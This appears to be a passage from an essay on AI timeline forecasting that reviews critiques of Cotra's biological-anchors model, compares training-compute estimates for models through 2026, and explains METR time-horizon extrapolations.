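Much of the criticism of Cotra's forecast had little to do with neuroscience. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. In his calculation, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computer prices never fell again, and 78% if they fell as Cotra expected. The price of computation differs by almost seven orders of magnitude between the two cases. A change that large in the brain estimate would also have mattered, but the evidence on neurons does not support one.

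Cotra's forecast went wrong on algorithmic progress, not hardware prices. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress deserved little trust, which proved to be the more important criticism.

Yudkowsky doubted that algorithmic progress could be expressed as a multiplier at all. He estimated that Cotra's rate implied a gain of about 50 times between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to reproduce any AI system of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power. He thought this was plainly false because the 2006 methods predated modern deep learning. Assuming a faster rate does not fully answer his objection, because the older methods might have failed with any amount of computing power, even if algorithms had become three times as efficient every year, a gain of about 14 million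 times over those 15 years.

*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) kept Cotra's model but changed its inputs, giving both a best guess and a more aggressive version.

| Input or result | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | 1e15 | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| FLOP/s of the AI model, relative to the brain | 10 times | About a third | A tenth |
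| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Weight on the short-horizon anchor | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Median year | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Hobbhahn's best guess brought the median forward by 16 years without changing the brain estimate. Part of the difference comes from his assumption that an AI model would need about a third of the brain's FLOP/s instead of ten times as many. Under Cotra's formula, that lowers the training requirement of the horizon anchors by about 2.7 orders of magnitude, which equals roughly five years of growth in effective compute if it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year.

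The FLOP/s of the AI model therefore matter in such a forecast. They depend on both the brain estimate and a guess about how artificial networks compare with brains. Hobbhahn changed only the guess, by a factor of about 30, which is more than most of the discoveries about neurons would change the brain estimate. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that, given the uncertainty in all the inputs, the forecasting model may hardly narrow the range of plausible dates.

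### Training compute in 2026

Developers seldom disclose how much computation they use to train their leading models. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) reproduces a chatbot's summary of outside estimates, which it attributes to Epoch AI. The estimates are about 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4, more than 1e26 for GPT-4.5 and about 5e25 for GPT-5. If the largest training runs have grown by a factor of 3.6 each year since GPT-4.5 appeared in early 2025, they reached about 1e27 FLOP by late 2026.

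Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to account for the better algorithms in later models. The last column of the table assumes that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020.

| Model | Training FLOP | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1e23 | 1e23 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2e25 | 5e26 |
| GPT-4.5, early 2025 | More than 1e26 | More than 2e28 |
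| GPT-5, 2025 | 5e25 | 1e28 |
| Largest runs of late 2026, extrapolated | 1e27 | 7e29 |

Another estimate is somewhat lower. Crox put the systems of late 2024 at 1e27 effective FLOP, which becomes about 1e29 after two years of growth at 10.7 times a year. By both estimates, the largest models of late 2026 are above the lifetime anchor's adjusted median of 1e28, one or two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median of 1e31, and about five orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median of 3e34. If growth continued at 10.7 times a year, the largest models would reach the medium-horizon median roughly five years later.

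These models are more capable than that comparison suggests. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described AI as able to do most tasks that take people seconds, making progress on tasks that take hours, and close to managing those that take a day. By December, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. She included long horizons because that feedback might arrive slowly. Models now do day-long tasks after far less training than the medium-horizon anchor requires, so skills learned from quicker feedback seem to carry over to longer work. Software is a favorable case, because a computer can often check the result. Even so, building AI has produced evidence about one of the largest uncertainties in her forecast.

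A higher brain estimate would change how we describe these training runs, but not what the resulting models can do. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, a training run of 1e27 FLOP is equivalent to about a thousand of the 32-year lifetimes in Cotra's lifetime anchor. If the brain performs 1e18 FLOP/s, the same run is equivalent to one.

GPT-5 also complicates the idea that training compute determines the pace of AI progress. OpenAI apparently trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, but it was better at most difficult problems, largely because it could reason at length before answering. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that long reasoning is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it altered how computation turns into ability. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers it too small a change to count as the new paradigm he expected. A commenter on the first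 piece adds that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, which limits how much of it developers can use.

Yudkowsky's own expectations have a mixed record. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design with 2021 training methods would stop bringing improvements at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Later models went well beyond GPT-4, though they used additional training methods. He was right that 2050 was too late as a central estimate. *Biological Anchors* reports that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

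### Forecasts that do without the brain

Recent forecasters have largely stopped using a brain estimate. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project kept Cotra's general approach but discarded the biological anchors and made his own estimate of the computation AI needs. The project's AI Futures Model, published in 2025, relies mainly on the length of the tasks AI can complete and how that length grows with effective compute.

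The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. A simple forecast extends the trend until the horizon is long enough:

years to wait = log2(horizon needed ÷ horizon now) × years per doubling

Suppose AI can now do a task that takes a working day, or eight hours, and needs to do one that takes a month of work, or about 170 hours. The length of task it can do has to double 4.4 times. This takes a little over two years if it doubles every six months, and about a year and a half if it doubles every four months. The calculation doesn't use an estimate of the brain's computational power, so revising that estimate a thousandfold would not change the date.

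The time horizon needed for serious self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, is still a matter of judgment. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the AI Futures team put it between a few weeks and a few months. Going from three weeks to three months takes about two more doublings, or another year if each takes six months. Performance on METR's tasks may also overstate how well a model performs on ordinary work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to check.

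All these forecasts assume that current methods will keep improving. If progress stalled well short of human abilities, researchers would have to ask again what brains do that AI doesn't, and a brain estimate could help them judge how much computation a different approach might need. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most people who still expect AI to take many decades think the current approach will fail.
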